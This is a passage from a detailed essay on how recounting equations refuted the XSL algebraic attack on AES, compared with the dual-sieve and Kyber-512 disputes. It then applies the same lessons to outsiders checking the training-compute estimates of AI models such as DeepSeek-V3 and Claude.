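Both work factors are calculated with the optimistic exponent of 2.376 and on the assumption that the *T*′ method helps as much as possible. On these figures, the repaired XSL would take slightly more work than plain XL, the method it was meant to improve on. Courtois and Pieprzyk had estimated a work factor of only 2^330 for XL, but Diem had since shown that some assumptions behind early XL estimates were too optimistic.

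These are lower limits for one particular repair, and another might behave differently. Cid and Leurent claim only that XSL "in its current form" is unlikely to solve the AES equations efficiently.

### What the figure of 2^238 means

An appendix to the same paper gives a figure of 2^238 for AES-128. This figure is hypothetical, so it does not conflict with 2^492 or with the finding that no *P* works. Cid and Leurent set aside the missing S-box relations, kept Courtois and Pieprzyk's assumption that all the generated equations are independent, and calculated how much work the method would take if the only change were a more careful count.

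The main correction concerns the neighbouring S-boxes. The original formula lets the attacker multiply each linear equation by terms from all the S-boxes, although the algorithm forbids the neighbours. Leaving those out reduces the number of equations by roughly a quarter at *P* = 9. Cid and Leurent also replaced the approximate formula for the number of terms with an exact sum. With the corrected counts, 8 is too small a value for *P* and 9 is just large enough. They put the number of terms at about 2^100 and the work at 2^238. (That is a loose rounding: their formula gives about 2^102 terms, which would put the work at 2^243.)

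Courtois and Pieprzyk's assumption of independence is certainly false. Even at *P* = 2, the product of two linear equations appears twice, as does the product of two S-box equations in the eprint version. Cid and Leurent therefore expected the true complexity to be much higher than 2^238. The figure still shows that the compact attack would not break AES-128 even if Courtois and Pieprzyk's assumption held.

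### Limits on the T′ method

Cid and Leurent also proved that the *T*′ method cannot produce the exponential growth in new equations that Courtois and Pieprzyk had expected.

Let *E* be the number of independent equations at the start. The attacker needs *E* to be greater than *T* − *T*′, and the excess, *E* − (*T* − *T*′), is the number of equations available for multiplication. A round that uses a new variable can add at most this excess to the previous round's yield. A round that returns to an earlier variable cannot yield more than the previous round did. Courtois and Pieprzyk's own worked example, which starts with 8 equations and an excess of 2, stays within these limits. Its four rounds yield 2, 3, 1 and 1 new equations.

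The method can also fail completely. Cid and Leurent constructed a system with the same numbers of variables and terms, but with 7 independent equations instead of 8. It has exactly one solution. The excess is 1, so for each variable the attacker has a single equation to multiply. For *x*₁ that equation is

1 + *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₄ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₄ = 0.

The variables are bits, so *x*₁ times *x*₁ is *x*₁. Multiplying the equation by *x*₁ turns 1 into *x*₁, *x*₂ into *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₄ into *x*₁*x*₄, and leaves the other three terms unchanged. Every term now occurs twice, and since 1 + 1 = 0, the result is 0 = 0. The same happens with the other four variables, so the method never produces a new equation.

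Cid and Leurent could not say how common such systems are, and they called the *T*′ method perhaps the least understood part of XL and its relatives. The method would hardly matter for AES-128, because by their corrected counts there are too few equations for it to start at *P* = 8, and the attacker no longer needs it at *P* = 9.

### Reduced monomials and the eprint attack on BES

Cid and Leurent's analysis did not apply to the most alarming figures, 2^100 and 2^87, because those figures came from applying the eprint version of XSL to BES, and that version does not discard the S-box equations. Lim and Khoo (2007) examined this case in *An Analysis of XSL Applied to BES* and concluded that the work factor for BES-128 is at least 2^401.

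Their argument starts from a peculiarity of the BES equations. Write the eight powers of an S-box's input as *w*₀ to *w*₇ and those of its output as *x*₀ to *x*₇. Every S-box equation then has one of three forms:

*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = 1, *w*ᵢ² = *w*ᵢ₊₁, *x*ᵢ² = *x*ᵢ₊₁,

with the numbering returning to 0 after 7. None of them contains a sum. Each equates one product of variables, or monomial, with another, and that remains true after the attacker multiplies both sides by further variables. All that the S-box equations can do, therefore, is sort the monomials into groups of equal value.

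If three S-boxes have inputs *a*, *c* and *e* and outputs *b*, *d* and *f*, the monomial *a*₂²*d*₄*e*₅*f*₅ equals *a*₃*d*₄, because *a*₂² equals *a*₃ and *e*₅*f*₅ equals 1. Lim and Khoo call monomials like *a*₃*d*₄ reduced, because no S-box contributes more than one variable to them. Each group contains exactly one reduced monomial. An S-box has 16 variables, so there are C(*S*, *i*) × 16^*i* reduced monomials with *i* variables. Summing this over *i* from 0 to *P* gives the exact number of terms that the S-box equations leave undetermined.

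At *P* = 3 the sum for BES-128 is 5.47 billion, whereas the original formula gives 6.55 billion. Courtois and Pieprzyk's formula therefore slightly understated the effect of the S-box equations. The serious error had to be in how it counted the linear equations. It gives 9.67 billion independent ones, easily enough to determine everything that is left.

### Free variables and the jump from 3 to 23

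To find out what the linear equations can do, Lim and Khoo considered them without the S-box equations. Every byte in an AES encryption comes from earlier bytes by a linear map, an addition or an S-box. Without the S-box equations, nothing connects an S-box's output to its input. Each S-box then introduces eight variables that can take any value, so the whole cipher has 8*S* free variables. The input variables of the S-boxes can be chosen as these free variables.

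The linear equations hold for every choice of values for the free variables. Multiplying and combining them can therefore never produce a relation between the free variables alone, or between products of them. The number of reduced monomials made up only of free variables is

*D*₁ = the sum of C(*S*, *i*) × 8^*i* for *i* from 0 to *P*.

At least this many terms stay undetermined, however many linear equations the attacker generates. Only the S-box equations can deal with them.

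Most of the S-box equations have no further help to give, since they only convert monomials into reduced form. The useful ones connect two reduced monomials. They take a reduced monomial with at most *P* − 1 variables and multiply it by a variable that already occurs in it, or by the inverse of one that does. The product is again reduced once the attacker replaces the square by the next power, or the inverse pair by 1. Coteanu and Ţîflea spell out the count: each S-box allows 16 cases with a square and 8 with an inverse pair. The other variables, at most *P* − 2 of them, can all be free variables from other S-boxes. The number of useful equations is then

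*D*₂ = 24 × *S* × the sum of C(*S* − 1, *i*) × 8^*i* for *i* from 0 to *P* − 2.

Linearization can succeed only if there are at least as many useful equations (*D*₂) as terms (*D*₁). At *P* = 3, the value used for both famous figures, BES-128 has 684 million terms and only 7.7 million useful equations, too few by a factor of nearly 90.

A larger *P* narrows the gap, but slowly. Comparing the largest term in each sum gives

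*D*₂ / *D*₁ ≈ 3*P*(*P* − 1) / 8(*S* − *P* + 1).

With *S* = 201 this ratio is about 0.96 at *P* = 22 and 1.06 at *P* = 23. The smallest possible value for BES-128 is therefore 23. Since the work grows with the number of terms, Lim and Khoo raised *D*₁ to the power 2.376 to obtain a minimum work factor:

| Cipher | S-boxes | Smallest *P* | *D*₁ | Work factor, at least | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
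| BES-128 | 201 | 23 | 5.90 × 10^50 | 2^401 | 2^128 |
| BES-192 | 417 | 33 | 5.86 × 10^78 | 2^622 | 2^192 |
| BES-256 | 501 | 36 | 3.80 × 10^87 | 2^691 | 2^256 |

The slides from Lim and Khoo's talk misprint *D*₁ for BES-256 as 3.80 × 10^78. Coteanu and Ţîflea, who reproduce the published paper's results, give 3.798 × 10^87, which matches the formula for *D*₁. The misprinted value would lead to about 2^620 instead of 2^691.

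*D*₁ alone is about 2^169 for BES-128, 2^262 for BES-192 and 2^291 for BES-256, which in each case exceeds the number of keys. Writing down each of the *D*₁ terms once would therefore take more work than exhaustive search, so the earlier disagreement between exponents of 3 and 2.376 no longer matters here.

For the eprint attack on BES, the same inequality rules out Courtois and Pieprzyk's hope that *P* might stay constant as a cipher gains rounds. More rounds mean more S-boxes, and the approximate ratio shows that *P* must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of S-boxes. Because the inequality sets only a minimum for *P*, it does not exclude their weaker suggestion that the work might grow less than exponentially.

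### What Lim and Khoo left open

*D*₂ must reach *D*₁ for XSL to work, but this does not guarantee success, because the useful equations may not all be independent. Lim and Khoo therefore present 2^401 as a minimum even if XSL works, and they list whether it works for any *P* as an open question.

In the abstract of "An Analysis of XSL Applied to BES", Lim and Khoo state that their paper and Cid and Leurent's together disprove the effectiveness of both versions of XSL against AES. Cid and Leurent analysed the compact version with the bit equations of AES, and Lim and Khoo analysed the eprint version with the equations of BES. Neither paper gives a new work factor for the eprint version with the bit equations, the combination that had produced the claimed break of AES-256 at 2^225 operations.

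Lim and Khoo observe that the original count for that case overlooks some terms. If a linear equation contains one variable of an S-box, the attacker may multiply the equation by another variable of the same S-box, which can create a product that never appears in the S-box equations. Lim and Khoo thought the missing terms made little difference.

Courtois and Pieprzyk also made no deduction for overlaps among the linear equations, an omission that Lim and Khoo considered likely to be very significant. The equation count for AES-256 exceeded the number of terms by only about 0.2%, so even a small deduction would make *P* = 7 insufficient. Lim and Khoo concluded that XSL was unlikely to work on the bit equations of AES, or on Serpent. Their judgement is well founded, but they did not calculate how many equations the deduction would remove.

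### The compact version on BES

Qu and Liu claimed one more break in *An XSL Analysis on BES*, presented at a conference for young computer scientists in 2008. They argued that the remaining combination, the compact version of XSL with the equations of BES, works on BES-128 with a complexity of 2^97.

Choy, Yap and Khoo (2009), in *An Analysis of the Compact XSL Attack on BES and Embedded SMS4*, pointed out errors in Qu and Liu's attack and showed that its complexity is at least 2^209.15. They adapted Lim and Khoo's earlier argument and extended it to cover the additional equations that the *T*′ method might supply. This lower bound is far below 2^401, but it applies to a different version of XSL. It still exceeds exhaustive search by a factor of about 2^81 if one operation takes as much work as one encryption. At Murphy and Robshaw's rough rate of 2^8 field operations per encryption, the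 factor would be about 2^73.

The abstract of the 2009 paper lists 2^100, 2^401 and 2^97 as complexities of attacks on BES-128, although the first is a number of encryptions and the second a number of field operations. When estimates differ by a factor of more than 2^100, this difference in units cannot change the conclusion.

In 2007 Ji and Hu embedded SMS4, a Chinese cipher with 128-bit keys, in a larger cipher called ESMS4, much as Murphy and Robshaw had embedded AES in BES. They claimed that the eprint version of XSL would break it with a complexity of 2^77. Choy, Yap and Khoo also examined this claim, but they analysed the compact version of XSL and found a minimum complexity of 2^216.58. Because the two figures describe different attacks, the higher one does not directly refute the lower.

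The table brings together the findings on AES and BES, with Qu and Liu's claim included for comparison.

| Author | Year | XSL version | Cipher | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coppersmith | 2002 | eprint, *T*′ step | AES | No work factor; most of the *T*′ gain already counted | Equations |
| Murphy and Robshaw | 2002 | eprint | BES-128 | 95.18 billion, against 91.94 billion terms | Equations |
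| Cid and Leurent | 2005 | compact, as described | AES-128 | No value of *P* works | None |
| Cid and Leurent | 2005 | compact, corrected count that ignores dependencies | AES-128 | 2^238 | Operations on bits |
| Cid and Leurent | 2005 | compact, repaired as sXL | AES-128 | At least about 2^492 | Operations on bits |
| Lim and Khoo | 2007 | eprint | BES-128 | At least 2^401 | Field operations |
| Lim and Khoo | 2007 | eprint | BES-192 | At least 2^622 | Field operations |
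| Lim and Khoo | 2007 | eprint | BES-256 | At least 2^691 | Field operations |
| Qu and Liu | 2008 | compact | BES-128 | 2^97 | "Complexity" |
| Choy, Yap and Khoo | 2009 | compact | BES-128 | At least 2^209.15 | "Complexity" |

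## Why the re-analysis settled the dispute, and what it depended on

The analysts who recounted the XSL equations showed that the attack, as published, does not find an AES key with less work than exhaustive search. They never agreed on a work factor. Their lower limits for 128-bit keys run from about 2^209 to 2^492, and Cid and Leurent found that the compact version, as described, cannot work at all. These results are consistent, because they concern different versions of the attack and different ways of writing AES as equations, but for the same reason nobody can combine them into a single work factor for XSL.

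Here, a dispute counts as settled when every analysis that holds up under checking gives the same answer, by a margin larger than any remaining disagreement about how to measure the work. This can happen even if the analysts disagree on the exact number and whoever made the original claim never concedes.

### The same answer by a wide margin

In 2002 the answer depended on conventions, since the claimed break of AES-256 held only with the optimistic exponent for linear algebra. By 2009 such choices no longer changed the answer. The lowest surviving figure is 2^209.15, for the compact attack on BES-128. If it was calculated with the exponent 2.376, as Lim and Khoo's figure was, the linear system has about 2^88 terms. With an exponent of 2, about the best that methods for very sparse systems achieve, the attack would take 2^176 field operations, or roughly 2^168 encryptions, which is still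 about a trillion times the work of exhaustive search.

This is also why the dispute ended even though Lim and Khoo left open whether XSL works for any value of *P*. XSL doesn't threaten AES users either way, because the eprint attack on BES-128 has a complexity of at least 2^401 if it works at all.

The re-analysis removed the support for the claimed break of AES-256, but nobody proved a lower limit on the attack's difficulty, which would have been a stronger result. Nor did anyone show that AES resists every attack based on equations. The only evidence on that wider question is the track record of such attacks. In the lecture slides *Algebraic Techniques in Cryptanalysis of Block Ciphers*, Albrecht labels 2002 "the breakthrough" and 2011 "the disillusion". According to the slides, by 2011 purely algebraic techniques had not broken any proper block cipher faster than other techniques could,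 though they had proved powerful against some stream ciphers and public-key schemes.

By early 2005, cryptographers had largely agreed that the XSL attack did not work, though the best evidence had yet to be published. They turned out to be right, but their consensus went further than the published arguments did at the time. That March, Dries Schellekens (2005) told a mailing list for the NetBSD operating system that everybody in the field except Nicolas Courtois agreed that algebraic attacks on AES do not work. He quoted Vincent Rijmen, one of the two designers of Rijndael: "The XSL attack is not an attack. It is a dream." As proof, he cited two papers and unpublished work by Claus Diem. Cid and Leurent drew on Diem's result later that year but still wrote that very little was known about how well XSL worked. Lim and Khoo's paper did not appear until 2007.

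NIST's 2021 review of AES, by Mouha, omits XSL from its table of 21 significant cryptanalytic results and does not discuss it in the text. Mouha set out to select only the most significant attacks, so the omission is a judgement of XSL's importance and not a refutation. The review concludes that two decades of public analysis have not shown AES to be significantly weaker than expected. Cryptanalysts still use equations to attack AES. Mouha describes meet-in-the-middle attacks as writing the cipher as a system of equations and then splitting it into groups that are easier to solve separately. The best of these attacks reach 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128.

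### Schneier's two predictions

Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram, September 15, 2002*, did not believe that anyone would learn "in our lifetimes" whether the 2^100 attack worked. He wrote that others could check the calculation, but that cryptographers could not be sure until someone improved the attack enough to make it practical. Murphy and Robshaw's note, dated less than six weeks later, showed that the count behind the 2^100 figure had to be wrong. Lim and Khoo presented their lower limit in March 2007, four and a half years after Schneier's essay.

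Schneier's pessimism applies more to confirming that the attack works than to showing that it doesn't. Confirming it would have required running the attack or proving that nearly all of its billions of equations were independent. To show that it fails with the claimed amount of computation, researchers only had to prove that there are too few useful equations, and a counting argument can do that even for a system too large for any computer to store.

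In October Schneier reported that several groups were working on XSL, and said that if the techniques worked, one of them should be able to "demonstrate something, on something, soon". Courtois and Pieprzyk had reported simulations on a toy cipher, but these evidently did not persuade their colleagues. The following year Biryukov and De Cannière still wrote, in *Block Ciphers and Systems of Quadratic Equations*, that nobody had demonstrated a practical attack of this type even on a small example.

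The lack of a demonstration was a fair reason for doubt, but it could not have settled the dispute. Experiments with XSL are difficult even on tiny ciphers, so a working method might also have gone years without being demonstrated. An argument worked out on paper, rather than an experiment, settled the dispute.

### Courtois's replies

Courtois did not concede. In a note on the original paper's preprint page, he and Pieprzyk warned that intuition about such attacks "is very tricky". They wrote that Coppersmith and Moh had once claimed to know that the attacks would fail, but said they had so far seen no "serious argument against XSL". The page was last revised on 9 November 2002, seventeen days after the date on Murphy and Robshaw's note.

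Soon afterwards Courtois went further in *Algebraic attacks and design of block ciphers, stream ciphers*, the abstract of a seminar talk at Rennes. He calls AES extremely weak against the new attacks and finds it "difficult to imagine a worse cipher". He grants that the attacks rest on unproven heuristics and that their exact complexity is an open problem. But he calls those who think AES is safe from them naive, including NIST and the European evaluation project NESSIE, and adds that to the best of his knowledge nothing allows anyone to say that the attacks will not work. He reportedly answered Rijmen's remark about a dream by saying that it might turn into a nightmare.

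The disagreement was partly about the burden of proof. Murphy and Robshaw held that nobody had substantiated any of the statements about the work needed to recover an AES key with XSL, while Courtois held that nobody had proved the attack would fail. In early 2003 both were right, because finding an overcount removes the reason to believe an estimate but doesn't show what the true figure is. Courtois's position became untenable, for the versions of the attack that others had analysed, only when Cid and Leurent, and then Lim and Khoo, supplied the missing negative results.

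Courtois then turned to a cipher designed for experiments. *How Fast can be Algebraic Attacks on Block Ciphers ?* (Courtois, 2006) introduced the Courtois Toy Cipher (CTC), whose S-boxes take only three bits, so that researchers could try algebraic attacks on an ordinary PC. He announced the first practical algebraic break of a block cipher with very many S-boxes and no special algebraic structure, and expected results on CTC to have deep implications for ciphers in general. *CTC2 and Fast Algebraic Attacks on Block Ciphers Revisited* (Courtois, 2007) presented a revised cipher that was much stronger against linear cryptanalysis, a standard statistical attack, and reported breaking up to 10 rounds of it by simple algebraic means.

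These were real demonstrations of the kind Schneier had asked for, but they did not revive the claim about AES. For CTC2, Courtois lists algebraic methods other than XSL, such as SAT solvers, which search for assignments that satisfy logical formulas. Conventional attacks also broke six to eight rounds of CTC2, one of them with only 64 chosen messages, because the cipher mixes its bits slowly. Much of the supporting work was also unavailable. In the summary of a talk at Dagstuhl, Courtois (2007) mentions a vast amount of work in several papers, "most of them not published". None of these replies contains a corrected count of independent equations for AES, the figure the critics had challenged.

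His view still appears in the literature. In their 2023 survey, Coteanu and Ţîflea reproduce Lim and Khoo's figure of 2^401 and state that XSL is no more efficient than exhaustive search, but in their conclusion they repeat that nobody has shown that XSL cannot break AES. The two statements are consistent only if "XSL" in the conclusion means some future method of the same family.

### How independent the analysts were

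Several of the analysts were not independent in the strict sense. Murphy and Robshaw were checking a figure that they had helped to create, though they had doubted it from the start. Courtois listed them among the inventors of the attack. They also had a reason to distance themselves from XSL, because they wanted readers to judge BES separately. They say in their note that BES's usefulness does not depend on XSL.

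Carlos Cid worked in the same group at Royal Holloway, University of London. He had already written a paper with the two of them on small versions of AES, and his analysis with Gaëtan Leurent, who was in Paris, uses the toy cipher from that paper. The three Royal Holloway authors also wrote a book together, *Algebraic Aspects of the Advanced Encryption Standard*.

Lim and Khoo worked in Singapore and had no part in producing the original figures. But Khoo also co-wrote the 2009 paper, which adapts the 2007 argument. A mistake in the reasoning about free variables could therefore undermine both limits, 2^401 and 2^209, so they are not two separate confirmations.

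Some of the other participants had opposite interests. Coppersmith had helped design MARS and Schneier Twofish, two of the ciphers that lost to Rijndael in the AES competition. A break of Rijndael would have caused them little embarrassment, yet Coppersmith was the first to object to the claimed break, and Schneier publicised his objection.

The clearest case of independent re-derivation concerns the equations used as an input to the estimates. Biryukov and De Cannière, at the Catholic University of Leuven, wrote out equation systems for six ciphers to compare them. For Rijndael they also built the system over the field of 256 elements, and although they counted equations and terms slightly differently, their totals agreed exactly with those of Murphy and Robshaw. They did not calculate how much computation any attack would need. Their agreement is useful because everyone who later analysed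 XSL on BES started from the same equations, so a mistake in them would have affected every result. Leuven was not neutral either, since Rijmen, one of Rijndael's designers, had taken his doctorate there.

None of these connections mattered much, because readers did not have to trust the analysts. Readers can verify Murphy and Robshaw's surplus of equations by multiplication, Coppersmith's objection fits in a short letter, and Lim and Khoo's limit requires only sums of binomial coefficients. The analysts' independence would have mattered far more if the case against XSL had consisted of measurements that only one group could make.

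### Five conditions

If outsiders are to settle disputes about AI systems in the same way, those disputes need to resemble this one in the respects that made the recounting decisive. There are five:

1. **Specification:** the object of the claim is public and completely specified.
2. **Unit and threshold:** both sides accept a unit of measurement and a value that separates success from failure.
3. **Derivation:** the originator derives the disputed figure from stated steps.
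4. **Checkers:** skilled outsiders are willing to do the work.
5. **Fragility:** the claim fails if one necessary step is missing.

AES fully met the condition on specification. Its standard defines every bit of the cipher, so groups in London, Leuven and Singapore could analyse the same cipher without asking anyone for access. On a cryptography mailing list, a participant claimed to have a powerful but secret test that AES failed. Bellovin (2006) replied in *Status of attacks on AES?* that he might as well hash the AES standard's PDF file, reduce the result modulo 257, get the prime number 5 and declare the cipher insecure. Without details, nobody could judge either method. He contrasted this with the XSL controversy, where there were claims and counterclaims, "but everything is public".

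The attack was less well specified than the cipher, so Cid and Leurent had to choose an interpretation of it before they could prove anything. A complete specification of both might have shortened the dispute by years.

Both camps accepted that an attack on AES-128 must take less work than exhaustive search, which requires 2^128 encryptions, so neither could redefine a break after the count had gone wrong. They agreed less closely on the unit of work, but the factor of about 2^8 between field operations and encryptions does not change the result when the margin is 2^73 or more.

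A threshold also applies only under particular assumptions about what the attacker can do. Mouha's table includes an attack on the full AES-256 with a work factor of only 2^99.5, but the attacker must obtain encryptions under several keys with a known mathematical relation, which users can prevent by generating their keys at random. Without this detail, comparing the figure with the threshold of 2^256 would make AES-256 look badly broken. The parties to the XSL dispute avoided this confusion because they all assumed one secret key and a small number of known messages.

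Courtois and Pieprzyk published the formulas they used to derive their estimate, so Murphy and Robshaw could apply them to BES and expose the miscount. If the paper had stated only that AES can be broken in 2^87 steps, Murphy and Robshaw would have had no calculation to check and could have replied only that they did not believe it.

The re-analysis depended on researchers being willing to check the paper, which was not guaranteed. According to Schneier, the paper was dense and hard to understand, and its results were so startling that many people discounted them after a brief stir. Crypto 2002 rejected it and accepted Murphy and Robshaw's paper. Researchers kept working because AES was important and because in their research culture a refutation can appear at a leading conference, as Cid and Leurent's did at Asiacrypt. Even so, only about ten people produced all the main objections, and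 they took seven years.

The claim was fragile, so critics could refute it by showing that XSL lacked enough independent equations, without working out how much computation the attack would really need. A claim based on an observed success is much harder to refute. If someone had actually recovered AES keys with XSL, a mistake in the theory would have made the result puzzling, but the attack would still have worked.

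But someone whose argument has been refuted can still try to repair it. The XSL critics dealt with this too. Cid and Leurent ruled out the natural repair, and Lim and Khoo's limit holds for every choice of *P*. Two later disputes in cryptography show how much depended on ruling out repairs and on the size of the margin.

### The dual-sieve attack: a refuted step and a working repair

Both disputes concern Kyber, a method for agreeing on secret keys. NIST selected Kyber in 2022 to withstand quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem of finding a secret from many linear equations that contain small random errors.

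A dual-sieve attack guesses part of the secret and gives each guess a score, which is the sum of contributions from an enormous number of short vectors. The attacker obtains these vectors with an algorithm called sieving. The correct guess should score highest. In 2021 Guo and Johansson made the scoring much faster, and in 2022 MATZOV, a unit of the Israeli army, published an improved version whose estimated computation fell below the security target for Kyber. These analyses calculated how often a wrong guess would beat the right one by treating the vectors' contributions as statistically independent.

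Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles (2023), in *Does the Dual-Sieve Attack on Learning with Errors Even Work?*, showed that this assumption leads to contradictions. In some cases it implies that the attack succeeds where a theorem rules success out, because so many wrong guesses exist that some fit the data better than the right one. In the cases relevant to Kyber, the assumption contradicts well-tested heuristics rather than theorems. In experiments on small instances, Ducas and Pulles also saw high-scoring wrong guesses far more often than the assumption allows. They concluded that the earlier papers had presumably overestimated the attack's chance of success by a significant amount.

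This case closely resembles XSL. The specification was again public, the estimate came from stated steps, and skilled outsiders showed that an assumption of independence (statistical here, linear in XSL) led to an impossible result. These outsiders could also support their argument with experiments, which the XSL critics could hardly do.

Yet the refutation did not settle how many operations the attack needs. In *Assessing the Impact of a Variant of MATZOV's Dual Attack on Kyber*, Carrier, Meyer-Hilfiger and colleagues (2024) modified the attack, analysed it without the faulty assumption and tested their analysis by experiment. They estimate that attacking Kyber-512, the smallest version, takes about 2^139.5 operations, which is 3.5 bits below NIST's target of 2^143. The critics were right about the faulty step, but the new estimate roughly matches what MATZOV had claimed. Finding a flaw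 in the analysis behind an estimate reliably discredits the estimate only if the analysis is hard to repair.

### Kyber-512: no agreed price for memory

Whether the estimate of 2^139.5 puts Kyber-512 below its target depends on the unit, which is in dispute. NIST requires Kyber-512, the smallest version, to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, and it estimates that exhaustive search on AES-128 takes about 2^143 logic gates, allowing 2^15 gates for each encryption. Exhaustive search needs almost no memory, while sieving needs an enormous amount and accesses it constantly. A plain gate count treats each access as almost no work. Counting data movement realistically raises the estimate for Kyber and leaves the one for AES almost unchanged. The size of the increase depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody will ever build.

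NIST argued that the work of accessing memory gives Kyber-512 enough of a margin. In October 2023 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein published a long essay accusing the agency of a basic error in that argument. He said it had multiplied the work of computing by the work of memory access when it should have added them. As an illustration, if each step of an attack needs 2^30 operations of computing and memory access equivalent to another 2^30, the step takes the equivalent of 2^31 operations, not 2^60. NIST disagreed with Bernstein's analysis, and Dustin Moody, who leads its post-quantum project, said there was no scientific certainty on the question.

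In the Kyber-512 dispute, the algorithms and calculations were public, and there were many expert critics. Readers could check the arithmetic, but it couldn't settle how much work a memory access should count as, because that depends on the chosen model of computation. In the XSL dispute, the margin was wide enough that uncertainty about the unit of work didn't change the conclusion. Kyber-512's plain gate count is within a few bits of the threshold, so counting memory access as substantial extra work can decide the answer.

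NIST published its final standard in August 2024 without an agreed figure. The standard includes Kyber-512 as ML-KEM-512 and assigns it to the same security category as AES-128, but NIST recommends the next larger version, ML-KEM-768, as the default. Users who follow that recommendation get a larger security margin and do not need the dispute about memory to be resolved.

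## Recomputing the compute behind an AI capability

Training compute, the total FLOP a developer uses to produce a model, is a rough AI counterpart of a work factor. The EU's AI Act sets a legal threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set theirs at 10^26, so a recount can decide whether a model falls under these laws. Of the five conditions that made the XSL recount decisive, specification is most often missing here, because many developers no longer publish how large their models are or how long they trained them.

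### Counting operations and counting chips

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of data. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. Running one token through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much again. The total is 6 FLOP for each parameter and token:

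training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens count each time. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many blocks. For these models, only the active parameters count.

The second method uses the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for a public database of AI models, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs.

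Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train iGPT-L, an OpenAI image model, from its training time, which was equivalent to roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. Multiplying that time by the V100's peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI had reported neither the utilisation nor the number format, which affects the peak speed, so Epoch AI had to assume both. It therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

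The first formula is also approximate. For the original transformer of 2017, which had 210 million parameters and was trained on 7.5 billion tokens, it gives 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer and gets about 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from 62 million parameters in lookup tables that convert words to numbers, which count towards the model's size but require almost no arithmetic.

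Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry in its database. It intends "confident" figures to be within a factor of 3 of the truth 90% of the time, "likely" figures within a factor of 10, and "speculative" figures within a factor of 31. An error of a factor of 31, or about 2^5, would have made no difference to the XSL dispute, where the lowest surviving estimate exceeds exhaustive search by a factor of at least 2^73. It can matter for AI models, whose compute is often within a factor of 31 of a legal threshold.

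### DeepSeek-V3 and the meaning of cost

When a developer publishes the inputs for both methods, outsiders can check one against the other. The Chinese company DeepSeek published these inputs in the technical report on its model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024.

| Input | Reported value | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | Yes, from the published model |
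| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | No |
| Pretraining time on H800 chips | 2.664 million GPU-hours | No |

The first formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The reported chip time is about 9.6 billion seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion FLOP per second. The H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format BF16. Utilisation against that peak was 35%, well within the usual range.

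But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format that doubles the chip's peak speed. Against that peak, utilisation was only 17%. This is low but believable, since part of the work still needed higher precision and the model was spread over many machines. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that DeepSeek restricted how many machines each token could be sent to, to reduce traffic between them.

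An estimate made from chip time alone depends heavily on the choice of format. With the FP8 peak and a utilisation of 40%, the hardware formula gives 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the figure from parameters and tokens. With the BF16 peak it gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only about 15% above that figure.

The arithmetic can rule out some false reports. Even at peak FP8 speed, with no time lost, the run would have needed about 460,000 GPU-hours, so any smaller claim would have been impossible. DeepSeek reported nearly six times that minimum, so its figure is physically possible. This does not prove that DeepSeek reported its tokens and chip time truthfully, because the two numbers would also pass this check if they were wrong in a consistent way.

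The public dispute was mostly about money. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours, which include the shorter stages after pretraining, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. When DeepSeek's models became widely known in January 2025, many people took this to be the cost of catching up with American companies. DeepSeek had already stated in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes the further training that turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model that attracted most of the attention.

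A fair comparison would set one training run against another, not against a company's total spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", several times DeepSeek's figure. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the whole company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

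Whether the cost of DeepSeek-V3 should include failed runs, salaries or the purchase of the chips depends on what the number is for, so recomputing the $5.576 million cannot settle the question. The price of the final run is enough for someone repeating a known recipe, but someone building a rival laboratory needs to know the whole budget.

### Anthropic's correction of public estimates

Outsiders don't know the parameter counts, token counts or chip time for Anthropic's models, so they have to estimate training compute from indirect evidence. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced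 the frontier.

Epoch AI publishes the best-documented estimates of this kind. Its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, five of them Claude models:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's remarks about cost |
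| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Possible scaling up from 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |

Kaplan's statement casts doubt on the methods behind these figures, especially for Opus 4, the only one of the five models with an estimate above 10^26. It does not directly contradict any of the figures, because Anthropic released all five models before 2026.

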